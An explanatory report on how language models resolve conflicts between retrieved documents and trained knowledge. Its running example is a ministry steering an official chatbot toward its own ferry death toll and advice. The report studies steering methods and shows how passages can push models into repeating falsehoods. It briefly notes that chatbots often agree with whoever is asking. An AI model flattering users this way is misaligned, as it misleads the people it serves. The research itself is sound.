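Current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. In slightly simplified form, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the update for one token as:

new vector = old vector + a + m

Here a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its feed-forward network.

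An attention head moves information from one part of the text to another. It gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. When the model is about to write the death toll, a head that puts most of its weight on the "12" in the communiqué can make 12 more likely.

A feed-forward layer works on one token's vector at a time. Researchers often describe it as a lookup table because, when the vector contains a certain pattern, the layer adds whatever training associated with that pattern. Once the vector represents a question about deaths on this ferry, a feed-forward layer could add something that makes the model more likely to answer 40.

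After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can estimate how much a single head contributed to the score for "12" or "40".

The two parts don't have cleanly separate roles. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that can turn a country's name into its capital, so heads store some facts too. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most neurons in the feed-forward layers it studied without changing the predictions much.

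### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, 2023) looked for the attention heads that settle a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training. They gave small open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They then calculated how far each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b pushed the output toward London over Warsaw. Some heads consistently pushed it toward the answer in the prompt, and others toward the answer from training.

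They then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, so that it subtracted part of what it would have added. The model then gave the false capital from the prompt 88% of the time and the true one 4% of the time. Pushing it towards the true capital was harder. The researchers warned that the mechanism might not apply to other tasks.

Jin and colleagues proposed a fuller account, based on two GPT-style models. Feed-forward layers early in the network add information to the vectors for the words in the prompt. Attention heads then carry the question to the last position in the text, where the answer will appear. The conflict arises at that position in the later layers, when memory heads and context heads both add their answers. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%, averaged over eight models.

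One of their experiments resembles the case of the citizen who pastes in a foreign article. When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence about a capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. It seemed to copy the answer from the true sentence rather than recalling it from memory. A chatbot could likewise copy the number 40 from the pasted article, and suppressing its memory heads would not prevent that.

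These models were small even for their time. Fouilhé and colleagues later studied newer model families by converting the vector after each layer into scores. In every family, the gap between the two answers' scores became decisive only in the second half of the network. This supports the claim about later layers, but it doesn't show that particular heads are responsible.

### Heads that switch roles

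Most of the early work used a single false sentence to create the conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) introduced the question set now known as ParaConflict, which Fouilhé and colleagues later reused. Each question comes with no conflicting text, with a single false sentence, or with a coherent passage making the same false claim.

They removed attention heads from the model Gemma one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal raised the probability of the false answer after a bare sentence. The table shows the change for the top four.

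| Removed head (layer, head) | After a bare false sentence | After a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing either of the last two heads made the false answer more likely in one case and less likely in the other. The paper calls all four "context heads", an odd label for heads whose removal favours the context, but the label doesn't affect the result. An operator who used one-line test sentences to find these heads and then removed them could make the model less likely to follow a real communiqué.

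Combining several changes was also unreliable. In another test, Li and colleagues tried to get the model to give the true answer despite a coherent false passage. The true answer's probability was 0.03 at first. It rose to 0.12 when they removed the head whose removal helped most, and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but it was only 0.14 when they removed the top ten. Removing an early head changes the vectors that later heads receive, so those later heads may behave differently.

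A simplified two-layer model in the same paper shows how one head can do both jobs. The model learns to recall facts and also to copy a word that followed an earlier mention of the same cue. When a prompt calls for both at once, it gives the remembered fact if

exp(C₂) · C₄ > exp(C₁) · C₃

and the copied word otherwise. C₂ sets how strongly the head attends to the subject of the fact, and C₄ how strongly it then outputs the associated answer. C₁ and C₃ do the same for the word to be copied. Suppose the question about the ferry gives C₂ = 2 and a terse communiqué gives C₁ = 1, with C₃ and C₄ both 1. The two sides are 7.4 and 2.7, so the model answers 40. If a more coherent communiqué raises C₁ to 2.5, the right side becomes 12.2 and the same head produces 12.

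To get around this, Li and colleagues select only heads that push in the wanted direction in every kind of conflict. They can identify these heads with as few as four examples. Their method, JuICE, then runs the model twice. The first run records those heads' outputs while the rest of the network is undisturbed, and the second adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs.

JuICE raised a Llama 3 model's average accuracy from 43.4% to 66.8% on five tests of following the context. Much of the gain came from tasks such as ending a familiar proverb with an unexpected word. Passages with swapped names are closer to the ferry case, and JuICE scored 35.3% on those, barely more than the 34.7% from context-aware decoding, a simpler method described below.

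### Feed-forward layers that overwrite the document

A reply can be wrong even when attention heads find the right passage. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-2-7B-chat and hand-labelled replies to examine cases where the reply contradicted a correct document or added unsupported claims.

The researchers scored each attention head by how closely the generated words matched the parts of the document it had attended to, and each feed-forward layer by how much it changed the model's prediction of the next token. On average, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher scores in accurate replies than in inaccurate ones. The later feed-forward layers changed the predictions more in the inaccurate replies.

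To test whether these parts were causing the errors, the researchers disturbed the heads that copy text and amplified the suspect feed-forward layers. Both changes made accurate replies less likely, and had a larger effect than the same changes elsewhere in the network. The researchers concluded that the copying heads sometimes missed the relevant text, but more often they found it and the model lost it while writing the reply. In the ferry example, a head may pick up the 12, but a later layer may then add enough support for 40 that the model writes 40 instead.

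The two scores can also flag suspicious replies. On the main test set, the better version of the detector ranked a random bad reply as more suspicious than a random good one about 75% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 82% for the larger Llama-2 model. The detector could help an operator choose which replies to review, but it is not accurate enough to block replies on its own. A companion method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the later feed-forward layers whenever a token looks suspicious. It reduced errors somewhat, as judged by GPT-4o.

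### What each method requires

| Way to strengthen context-following | Access needed | Preparation | Extra cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The prompt | Testing several wordings | Almost none |
| Further model calls that check the reply | The prompt | Writing the checks | Several calls |
| Context-aware decoding | Scores for all candidate tokens | Choosing a strength | About twice the computation |
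| Preference training | The weights | Conflicting examples and a training run | None |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Questions, a reward and much more sampling | None |
| Changing attention heads | The weights and internal values | Finding suitable heads | Little, or about double for two runs |

A ministry that uses a model through an ordinary commercial interface sends and receives text, so it can use only the methods in the first two rows. Some interfaces also return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but this doesn't make context-aware decoding practical, because that method has to combine two full sets of scores before choosing each token. The vendor could apply the other methods for the ministry. An operator with an open model, like the Hong Kong centre, could apply all the methods itself.

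### Prompt wording and second checks

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, told six open models to follow the passage even if it contradicted their own knowledge. The models averaged 60.3 on passages with swapped names, up from 56.9 when simply told to use the passage. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test in which the passage supports a false option, their average rose from 63.6 to 64.8.

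A different framing can have a larger effect, depending on the model. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a prompt that combines an instruction with an "opinion" framing. This framing presents the passage as someone's account and asks for the answer according to that person. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 24% to 58% for Qwen2-7B but fell from 36% to 33% for Llama-3-8B. In the ferry example, the question would become "According to the ministry, how many people died?" The reply would then accurately report the ministry's position, even if the ministry is wrong.

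*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on 11 models, with 12 candidate prompts for each of three sets of questions. The best prompts brought models close to a perfect score on artificial one-line contradictions, such as a sentence placing Barack Obama's birth in France. The gains were much smaller on altered Wikipedia passages and real fact-checking material. Prompting still avoided the large losses that some more elaborate methods caused.

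They also tested a method in which separate model calls judge whether the passage is relevant and whether the draft answer is faithful to it. The model then revises its answer. This requires no training or special access, but it mostly helped models ignore irrelevant passages. It did little when a relevant passage contradicted what they had learned, so it probably wouldn't help the 12 much.

### Context-aware decoding

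Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which works on the scores just before the model chooses each token. The software runs the model once with the document and question, and once with the question alone. It then combines the two results:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document − a × score without it

The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The formula favours tokens that the document made more likely.

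Suppose the citizen asks how many people died, and only "12" and "40" are plausible answers. With a = 0.5, the scores might be:

| | "12" | "40" |
|---|---|---|
| With the communiqué | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Without it | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Adjusted | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 | 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.10 |

For two candidates, the probability of "12" depends only on the difference between their scores. Before the adjustment it is 1 / (1 + e^(2.4 − 2.0)), or about 40%. Afterwards it is 1 / (1 + e^(2.10 − 2.75)), or about 66%. The communiqué had already raised the score for 12 and lowered the score for 40, but not enough to put 12 ahead. The formula puts 12 ahead by enlarging both changes.

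If the software always picks the top token, the reply is 12. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, as many chatbots do, about a third of the replies would still be 40. With a = 1, the adjusted scores are 3.5 and 1.8, and the probability of "12" is about 85%.

With a = 1, Shi and colleagues raised LLaMA-30B's score on passages with swapped names from 9.6% to 37.7%, though it still got most of the questions wrong. FLAN-T5, which already had instruction training and started at 73.0%, gained only about four points. The method needs no training, but it roughly doubles the computation.

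### Training on conflicting examples

A developer can instead change the model's weights so that it favours the document by default. Longpre and colleagues showed that adding altered passages to the training data makes a model much less likely to ignore the document it is given. Bi and colleagues used preference training for the same purpose.

They took real facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata and had a language model write descriptions containing them. They then replaced names to make the facts false. In one description, the English footballer Bobby Moore became a citizen of the United States. For each question they prepared a "faithful" answer that followed the altered text and a "stubborn" one that followed reality. Training then made the faithful answer more likely relative to the stubborn one, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a single example, the loss it tries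 to reduce is:

L = −log σ(β · log(p_f / q_f) − β · log(p_s / q_s))

Here p_f and p_s are the model's current probabilities for the faithful and stubborn answers, and q_f and q_s are their probabilities before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model keeps to its original behaviour.

Suppose β is 1 and the model gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.4 and the answer 40 a probability of 0.6. The loss starts at about 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the ratios are 2 and 1/3, and the loss falls to about 0.15.

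Training the models on answers that followed the altered text, paired with answers to avoid that kept to what the model already knew, raised the share of answers to simple questions that followed the text from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B. Training on only the answers that followed the text brought Llama-2 to just 63.2%. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, Llama-2 improved less with the paired answers, from 45.4% to 54.3%. The altered passages had swapped names, so a model should need less training to follow a coherent communiqué.

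Preparing the examples and running the training are expensive, but the finished model costs no more to run. Fine-tuning can also improve a smaller model enough for it to replace a larger one. In their comparison, Hagström and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on examples whose passages were relevant, irrelevant, conflicting or missing, and it matched a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without fine-tuning on Wikipedia questions.

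An operator may have to repeat this work with each new base model. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Ministral-3 answered from memory about 21 percentage points more often than its base version. Qwen3's post-training had the opposite effect, reducing answers from memory by about 13 points. A ministry that upgrades its model could therefore end up with a chatbot that follows the supplied sources less often, even with the same prompt and corpus.

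### Reinforcement learning

Preference training uses answers written in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones. Recent work on context-following often uses a method called GRPO. For each question and passage, the model writes a group of answers, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

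If three of four answers to the ferry question are 12, with a reward of 1 each, and one is 40, with a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each answer of 12 then has an advantage of about +0.58, and the answer of 40 has an advantage of about −1.73. The model learns nothing from a question when all four answers agree, so the operator needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

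*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) scores the answers with fixed rules instead of paying people to compare them. The rules need care, because a rule that only checks whether the reply contains "12" also rewards "either 12 or 40".

Another weakness is that a correct final answer can follow reasoning that ignored the document. *GRACE* (2026) therefore has a small model judge whether each reasoning step is faithful to the context, and adds that judgment to the reward. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) first fine-tunes the model to pick out evidence from the context as it reasons, then rewards it for using that evidence on progressively harder questions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) trains on two contrasting contexts for each question, so the model practises responding to the passage it is given.

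All of this requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computation, since the model must write several answers for every training question. The operator must also decide when the document should override what the model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata mentions work that uses reinforcement learning to train models to choose between the two kinds of knowledge. An operator that always wants its documents to prevail would have little use for such training.

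### When the document is wrong

All these methods also make a model repeat its documents' mistakes. Suppose an editor types £12,000 on a benefits page where the income limit should be £40,000, and the model learned the correct figure in training. If the scores are the same as in the ferry example, context-aware decoding with a = 0.5 raises the probability of the misprint from 40% to 66%, because the formula doesn't take into account which figure is correct.

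A model scores higher on passages with swapped names, or on FaithEval, when it more often repeats a falsehood from its document. Researchers use false passages so that they can tell whether an answer came from the document or from training, but the scores also measure how easily a bad document could mislead the model. Bi and colleagues found that their tuned models kept their general abilities on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but this does not measure whether the models had become less able to notice a mistake in a document.

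Forcing a model to follow its document can damage answers even when the document is right. Lee and colleagues gave models ordinary, accurate passages and found that context-aware decoding made 7.1% of the models' otherwise correct answers wrong. One passage listed the actress Rashida Jones in the role of Zooey Rice. When asked who played the character, Llama-3.1-8B normally answered correctly, but with context-aware decoding it answered "Zooey Rice".

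This happens because the formula penalises answers that already scored high without the document. Suppose the communiqué and the foreign press both correctly report that the ferry sank on a Monday, but the communiqué is dated Tuesday. Without the document, "Monday" might score 3.0 and "Tuesday" 0. With it, "Monday" stays at 3.0 and "Tuesday" rises to 2.0 because the word now appears in the text. With a = 1, the adjusted scores are 3.0 for "Monday" and 4.0 for "Tuesday", so the chatbot gives the wrong day.

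Several variants try to prevent this. AdaCAD changes the strength according to how far the two sets of probabilities differ. Lee and colleagues' own method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), compares the full prompt with two altered versions. One replaces the instruction with its opposite, telling the model to ignore the passage, and the other swaps in an unrelated passage. Each comparison has its own strength:

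adjusted score = s + 1.0 × (s − s_opposite) + 0.5 × (s − s_unrelated)

Here s is the score with the full prompt, and the other two scores are for the altered versions. The researchers found that the instruction matters mostly when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, so they could strengthen its effect considerably without doing much harm when the passage and the training agree. The table shows the change in score compared with ordinary decoding, averaged over six models.

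| Method | Passages that contradict training | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| FCD | +7.2 | +0.8 |

FCD still turned 3.7% of the correct answers on ordinary passages wrong, but its gains elsewhere made up for them. It takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary decoding. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes another variant meant to avoid this damage. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, that variant's average over both kinds of passage was 3.8 points below FCD's and about the same as the average with no special method.

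Hagström and colleagues found that no method worked well with both relevant and irrelevant passages. On Wikipedia questions, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters used relevant passages correctly 74% of the time, but kept its own answer only 46% of the time when the passage was irrelevant. A smaller Qwen model with the extra checking calls scored 59% with relevant passages and 73% with irrelevant ones. A ministry would score the irrelevant cases differently, because it would usually want its chatbot to decline to answer rather than answer from memory.

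None of these remedies distinguishes true documents from false ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and advise anyone who retrieves text from sources they don't control to check it before using FCD. A ministry controls its corpus, but it can still publish a misprint or leave a provisional count online.

Context-aware decoding could help find such errors because it already calculates one answer with the document and one without it. An operator could log every question on which the two answers differ greatly and send the passage to an editor. The editor would find and correct the misprint on the benefits page, but the log would also show the figure of 40 for the ferry, which the ministry had set out to override.

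## Whether approved documents change a model's values

A ministry that gets its chatbot to answer 12 has controlled only which number the chatbot gives. It probably also wants the chatbot to repeat that no official was to blame for the sinking, and to advise grieving relatives roughly as the ministry would. An approved document would have to affect the chatbot's answers differently in each case.

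A state-approved account of a fatal accident might give the death toll, which is a fact that evidence could settle. It might also conclude that the ministry did not neglect safety inspections, which is a judgment that people may dispute. That judgment may reflect a more general way of judging, such as a tendency to put public calm ahead of a family's right to complain. People usually mean this general way of judging when they talk about a model's values, and it also affects answers to questions that no document mentions.

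Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't permanently change the model's values. A document might still change how the model judges while the document is in the context. There is strong evidence that models take facts from retrieved documents, reasonable evidence that they take verdicts, and little evidence that they take ways of judging.

### Facts that never change are the easiest to override

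DynamicQA, a set of questions that Augenstein's group published in 2024, divides facts into static (with a single answer), temporal (changing over time) and disputable (depending on the viewpoint). The researchers gave models passages with altered answers and measured persuasion, meaning how far each passage shifted a model's probabilities for different answers.

The researchers found that passages changed models' answers most easily on static facts, such as where a long-dead poet was born, and least easily on facts that change often, such as who is prime minister. This is the opposite of what one would hope.

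The effect was consistent but small. According to Jeripity Venkata, persuasion had a correlation of −0.27 with how changeable a fact is, compared with −0.10 for how famous its subject is. Changeability therefore accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in persuasion (−0.27 squared is about 0.07). The model's own uncertainty doesn't seem to explain the effect. Uncertainty, measured by how much the meaning of the model's answers varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly, had almost no correlation with persuasion (0.003).

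Jeripity Venkata looked for the same pattern among stable facts, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry as a sign of changeability. After controlling for fame, the number of edits had no predictive value (p = 0.893). The two results are compatible because a film's director, for example, stays the same, so edits to the film's entry mostly reflect how active the editors were.

The ferry's death toll is a static fact, even if early counts were provisional, while the question of who was to blame is disputable. If a ministry tests its chatbot on the toll and gets the answer 12 every time, it has tested the easier case. Augenstein reports the result for temporal and disputable facts together, so it is unclear how much harder the question of blame would be.

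### How a model chooses between conflicting passages

When a model is given passages with opposite answers, their wording can determine which answer it repeats. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer and whether humans are fundamentally good. For each question, they gave models two passages from real websites with opposite answers and told the models to use only that text. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

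The winning passages tended to be the most relevant to the question. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question substantially raised a passage's win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or slightly lowered it. Augenstein's group later found a similar pattern with real fact-checking evidence. References to outside sources hardly mattered, but models relied heavily on text from fact-checking sites, perhaps because it is direct and assertive.

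Wan and colleagues tested models from 2023, and current ones may weigh evidence better. If they don't, they would probably favor a short official page headed "Was the ministry to blame for the ferry accident?" over a careful inquiry report that reaches the subject on page 90. The ministry could gain this advantage without changing its argument.

Those passages came without web addresses or dates, so the models had little to go on if they were to favour an official source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source directly. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, for example about someone's nationality. Because everything was fictional, the models had learned nothing about it in training. The researchers then labelled the tables with invented sources and measured how the labels changed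 the answer:

source preference = P(answer A with labels) − P(answer A without labels)

If a model chooses A 50% of the time without source labels and 60% of the time when labels attribute A to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the government source is 10 percentage points.

Overall, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Most models rarely chose the option of saying that the question couldn't be answered, even though nothing in the tables showed which was right.

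When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models came to prefer it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. Identical tables from two different users produced a shift of 34 points. But putting both users' names on a single table produced a shift of only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's. The models were apparently responding much more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed.

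In a closed index, the effect of repetition works in the authority's favour. If the state news agency and several regional papers reprint a communiqué, the search may return the same sentence five times. A citizen who pastes in a foreign article that makes its claim twice could gain a similar advantage. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

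Schuster and colleagues deliberately left out matters of opinion, so their ranking may not apply when a model judges the government's own conduct. A model has presumably learned from many texts that governments play down their mistakes, so a government label might make it trust the communiqué less on the question of blame. The researchers mention a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

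### Partisan documents

Nguyen, Dutta and colleagues gave models articles from left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets and found that the articles significantly affected what the models wrote about immigration and crime reduction. This could happen whether the models were summarising the articles or had adopted their outlook for the length of the conversation.

The same ambiguity affects a more detailed experiment. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) built an index from academic articles on Covid-19. Some of the articles promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and others followed accepted standards. They used groups of words that tend to occur together to sort the articles into contrasting styles of argument. Four models then answered two questions on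 each of 18 topics, five times each, with and without retrieved passages.

When the models were given the passages, their answers became more similar to the retrieved articles, both in vocabulary and in a numerical measure of meaning. The similarity increased further when the prompt also described the ideology, listed its typical words and told the model to reflect them. But a model that copies phrases from a passage will produce a similar answer whatever it would recommend to a patient, and the ordinary prompt told the models to use only the passages. The contrasts also weren't always between opposing views. One was between articles promoting hydroxychloroquine and articles on the pandemic's psychological effects, so part of the similarity could come from the subject alone.

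A follow-up by Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The answers resembled the ideological texts most at moderate settings and less at low ones. An operator who tests a chatbot at one temperature and deploys it at another could therefore misjudge how strongly its answers will reflect the corpus's slant.

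A better way to test whether a model's values have changed is to give it positions on some subjects and ask it about others. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) did this without a search step in *Political Plasticity*. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, covering topics such as violent sports and subsidies for the arts. They then tried to push each model to the left and to the right, and compared its answers.

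Putting a political description in the system message had little effect on most models. The exceptions were Gemma2, a small model, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which shifted noticeably on both kinds of freedom. Some descriptions only told the model to take a left-wing or right-wing position, while others set out positions on nine subjects, including vaccines, immigration and the death penalty. A ministry that puts its principles in the system message may therefore have little effect on most models.

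Worked examples in the user's message had a larger effect. The researchers turned the nine subjects into questions with left-wing or right-wing answers and showed the model four of them before each test question. Most models now shifted, mainly on economic questions, and they shifted more as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

A control experiment suggests that most of the models had not picked up an ideology. The researchers reversed the test questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. A model that had done so should have reversed its answers too. Most models instead shifted in the wrong direction, as they might if left-wing examples merely made "yes" more likely. Only Gemma2 and the GPT-5 models kept the expected pattern. In a final test, which used both versions of the questions in six languages, the GPT-5 models still shifted on both kinds of freedom, while the much larger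 Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English.

Examples can therefore give a model something like a political outlook that affects its answers to questions the examples don't mention, at least in some newer models. It is less certain whether retrieved speeches or official editorials would do the same, because each example paired a question with the answer the model was supposed to give, and few official documents are written that way.

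### Describing values and having them

A model can also use a document about values to describe what someone else would think. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) asked Llama 2 to predict how national parties had answered a questionnaire on European politics. It was right 69.7% of the time when given only a party's name and country, and 74.9% when given a statement of the party's position, although the statements made its predictions worse for far-right parties.

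Chalkidis and Brandl fine-tuned a model on speeches from the European Parliament to change its answers. The tuned models moved substantially towards groups with a consistent ideology, such as the Greens, and less reliably towards the broad centre-right group. Even after tuning, a model often chose one option and gave reasons for another. The researchers didn't test whether retrieving the speeches would also change the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that training was necessary.

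The main experiment on retrieving values, *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025), is also about prediction. It used the World Values Survey, which contains answers from 97,221 people around the world on subjects such as religion, trust and politics. A language model summarised each person's background and values. The test used people from six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. For each test person, the system retrieved the values of three people with a similar background, and the model had to answer as the test person would.

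| Information about the person | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Background | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| Background and the values of three similar people | 62.0% | 59.8% |

The researchers reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, so random guessing would score about 50%. Most of the improvement came from information about the person's background. The retrieved values added 4.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for Gemini. Retrieving ten people's values instead of three lowered GPT-4o mini's score to 60.7%.

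One test question asked whether a 27-year-old Chinese man with a postgraduate education would agree that the government should not interfere in how many children people have. The retrieved profiles included a 28-year-old man who valued personal autonomy and distrusted institutions. Another question asked the same model to predict a 63-year-old American Protestant man's view of premarital sex. The model could predict each man's answer without sharing his values, as a pollster can. A ministry's chatbot could likewise describe the ministry's principles accurately and still give advice that doesn't follow them.

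Open-ended writing is a better test of a model's values, because the task leaves the content up to the model. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of task using models with access to a database of cultural information or, in Gemini's case, to a web search.

Search made Gemini considerably more accurate on multiple-choice questions, raising its score on everyday life in Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. Without search, it had named Real Madrid as the country's most popular sports team, when the right answer was "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club. But search also made Gemini more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype, even though it could have answered that it was unsure.

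The researchers then asked Gemini for stories set in ten countries, such as one about people of different ages eating together and behaving acceptably. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were, on a scale from 0 to 4. Neither the database nor the search made a statistically significant difference to the ratings (F = 0.18, p = 0.827).

Some grounded stories did contain more local dishes and games. Search also sometimes led Gemini to summarise information instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings. The result may therefore understate what search can do. It also measures cultural fluency, which is related to values but not the same thing. It is still the closest published comparison to an official chatbot that has to give advice instead of looking up an answer.

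### Advice to a bereaved family

Suppose a woman writes to the ministry's chatbot that her sister died on the ferry. The ministry has offered the family compensation if they agree not to talk to journalists. Her father wants to accept and she doesn't, so she asks what they should do.

The approved corpus contains the communiqué, a notice about compensation and a speech in which the minister said that national unity comes before private grievances. None of them covers what this family should do. The search would probably return the compensation notice, which is on the same subject as her message, and perhaps the communiqué. It would be less likely to return the speech, especially if the minister gave it on another occasion and never mentioned ferries. Retrieval is poorly suited to general principles because it selects passages that resemble the question, and a principle is supposed to apply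 to questions it doesn't resemble.

The reply might then give the amount on offer and the deadline, both accurately cited, and suggest that the family see a lawyer before signing anything. That suggestion would most likely come from the base model's training. Someone checking the citations would find nothing wrong, yet the advice might be the opposite of what the minister would have wanted.

Even if the search found the speech, the principle wouldn't determine the answer in a particular case. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared how more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered abstract questionnaires about values with the priorities they chose in over 6,000 concrete situations. The questionnaires predicted those priorities only weakly, and priorities could reverse from one topic to another. For example, a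 person can sincerely value national unity and still tell a grieving friend to talk to a reporter.

Yao and colleagues also found that similar answers can come from different priorities. A chatbot might advise the family to accept the money because the minister asked for unity, because lawsuits take years, or because a quarrel would hurt the father. These reasons lead to different advice once the details change, for instance if the father also wants to refuse. Similarly, a chatbot that cites an approved fatwa has not necessarily adopted the method behind it, since schools of Islamic law can reach the same ruling by different routes. A chatbot can therefore cite an approved source accurately and reach the conclusion the authority wanted without sharing the authority's values.

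An operator who wants more influence over such advice could add sample replies to the corpus. *Political Plasticity* found worked examples more effective than descriptions of a position. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* describes a system that retrieves examples of preferred and dispreferred answers and shows both to the model. Without any training, this made five widely used models better at refusing requests in adversarial attacks and improved their performance on general human preferences. This is the best evidence in this report that retrieved documents can influence how a model judges what to say.

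The ministry could write a hundred exchanges with bereaved families, each with an approved and a rejected reply. The chatbot would probably start to sound like the ministry when answering relatives. But a sample reply about compensation and journalists would almost give the chatbot the answer to this woman's question, so its response to her would show little about its values. A fair test would need requests unlike the samples, such as one from a ferry worker who knows that the lifeboats were faulty and is afraid of losing his job.

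None of these studies tested an official chatbot this way, but anyone with access to the base model and the documents could. They would give the model the same requests with the approved corpus, with no corpus, and with documents that take the opposite view. People who didn't know which documents the model had been given, if any, would then judge what each reply advised and prioritized. It would also help to send some requests from the father's side, because chatbots often agree with whoever is asking.

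The test would need a fair number of replies. Suppose that 80 out of 100 replies recommend a lawyer without the corpus and 70 out of 100 do so with it. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 400 replies in each group the standard error falls to about 3 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that the approved documents had changed the advice.

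## What happens when retrieval finds nothing useful

The chatbot gave advice on what the bereaved family should do, even though none of the ministry's documents covered it. Every approved corpus has gaps like this. When a question falls into one, the response depends partly on how the search failed and partly on the fallback the operator has chosen.

### Four kinds of failed search

Suppose a citizen asks the ministry's chatbot how many lifeboats the ferry carried. The search can fail in four ways:

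| Result | What happened | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No passage scored above the cut-off | Only the instructions and the conversation |
| Irrelevant | There is no cut-off, so the search returned the timetable and a notice about harbour parking | Official text that has nothing to do with the question |
| Related but insufficient | The communiqué and the rescue report passed the cut-off, but neither mentions lifeboats | Official text about the accident, without the number |
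| Cut off | An inspection report gives the number but scored 0.71, below the cut-off of 0.75 | The same as if the report did not exist |

When an overly strict cut-off discards the inspection report, the model receives the same input as if the report weren't in the collection. It may then wrongly tell the citizen that no official document gives the number. The operator can find such mistakes only if the logs keep the discarded passages and their scores. Even without a cut-off, a passage can be missed because it ranks too low. In an experiment in *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a search that returned five passages per question missed the right one for 9% of the questions that the documents could answer.

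Irrelevant results are common because a semantic search returns its top-ranked passages even when the answer isn't in the index, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. A web cache reports a miss when it doesn't hold a page, but an operator who wants a similar signal from semantic search has to add one, such as a score cut-off or a separate check on the passages.

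### When the model receives no passages

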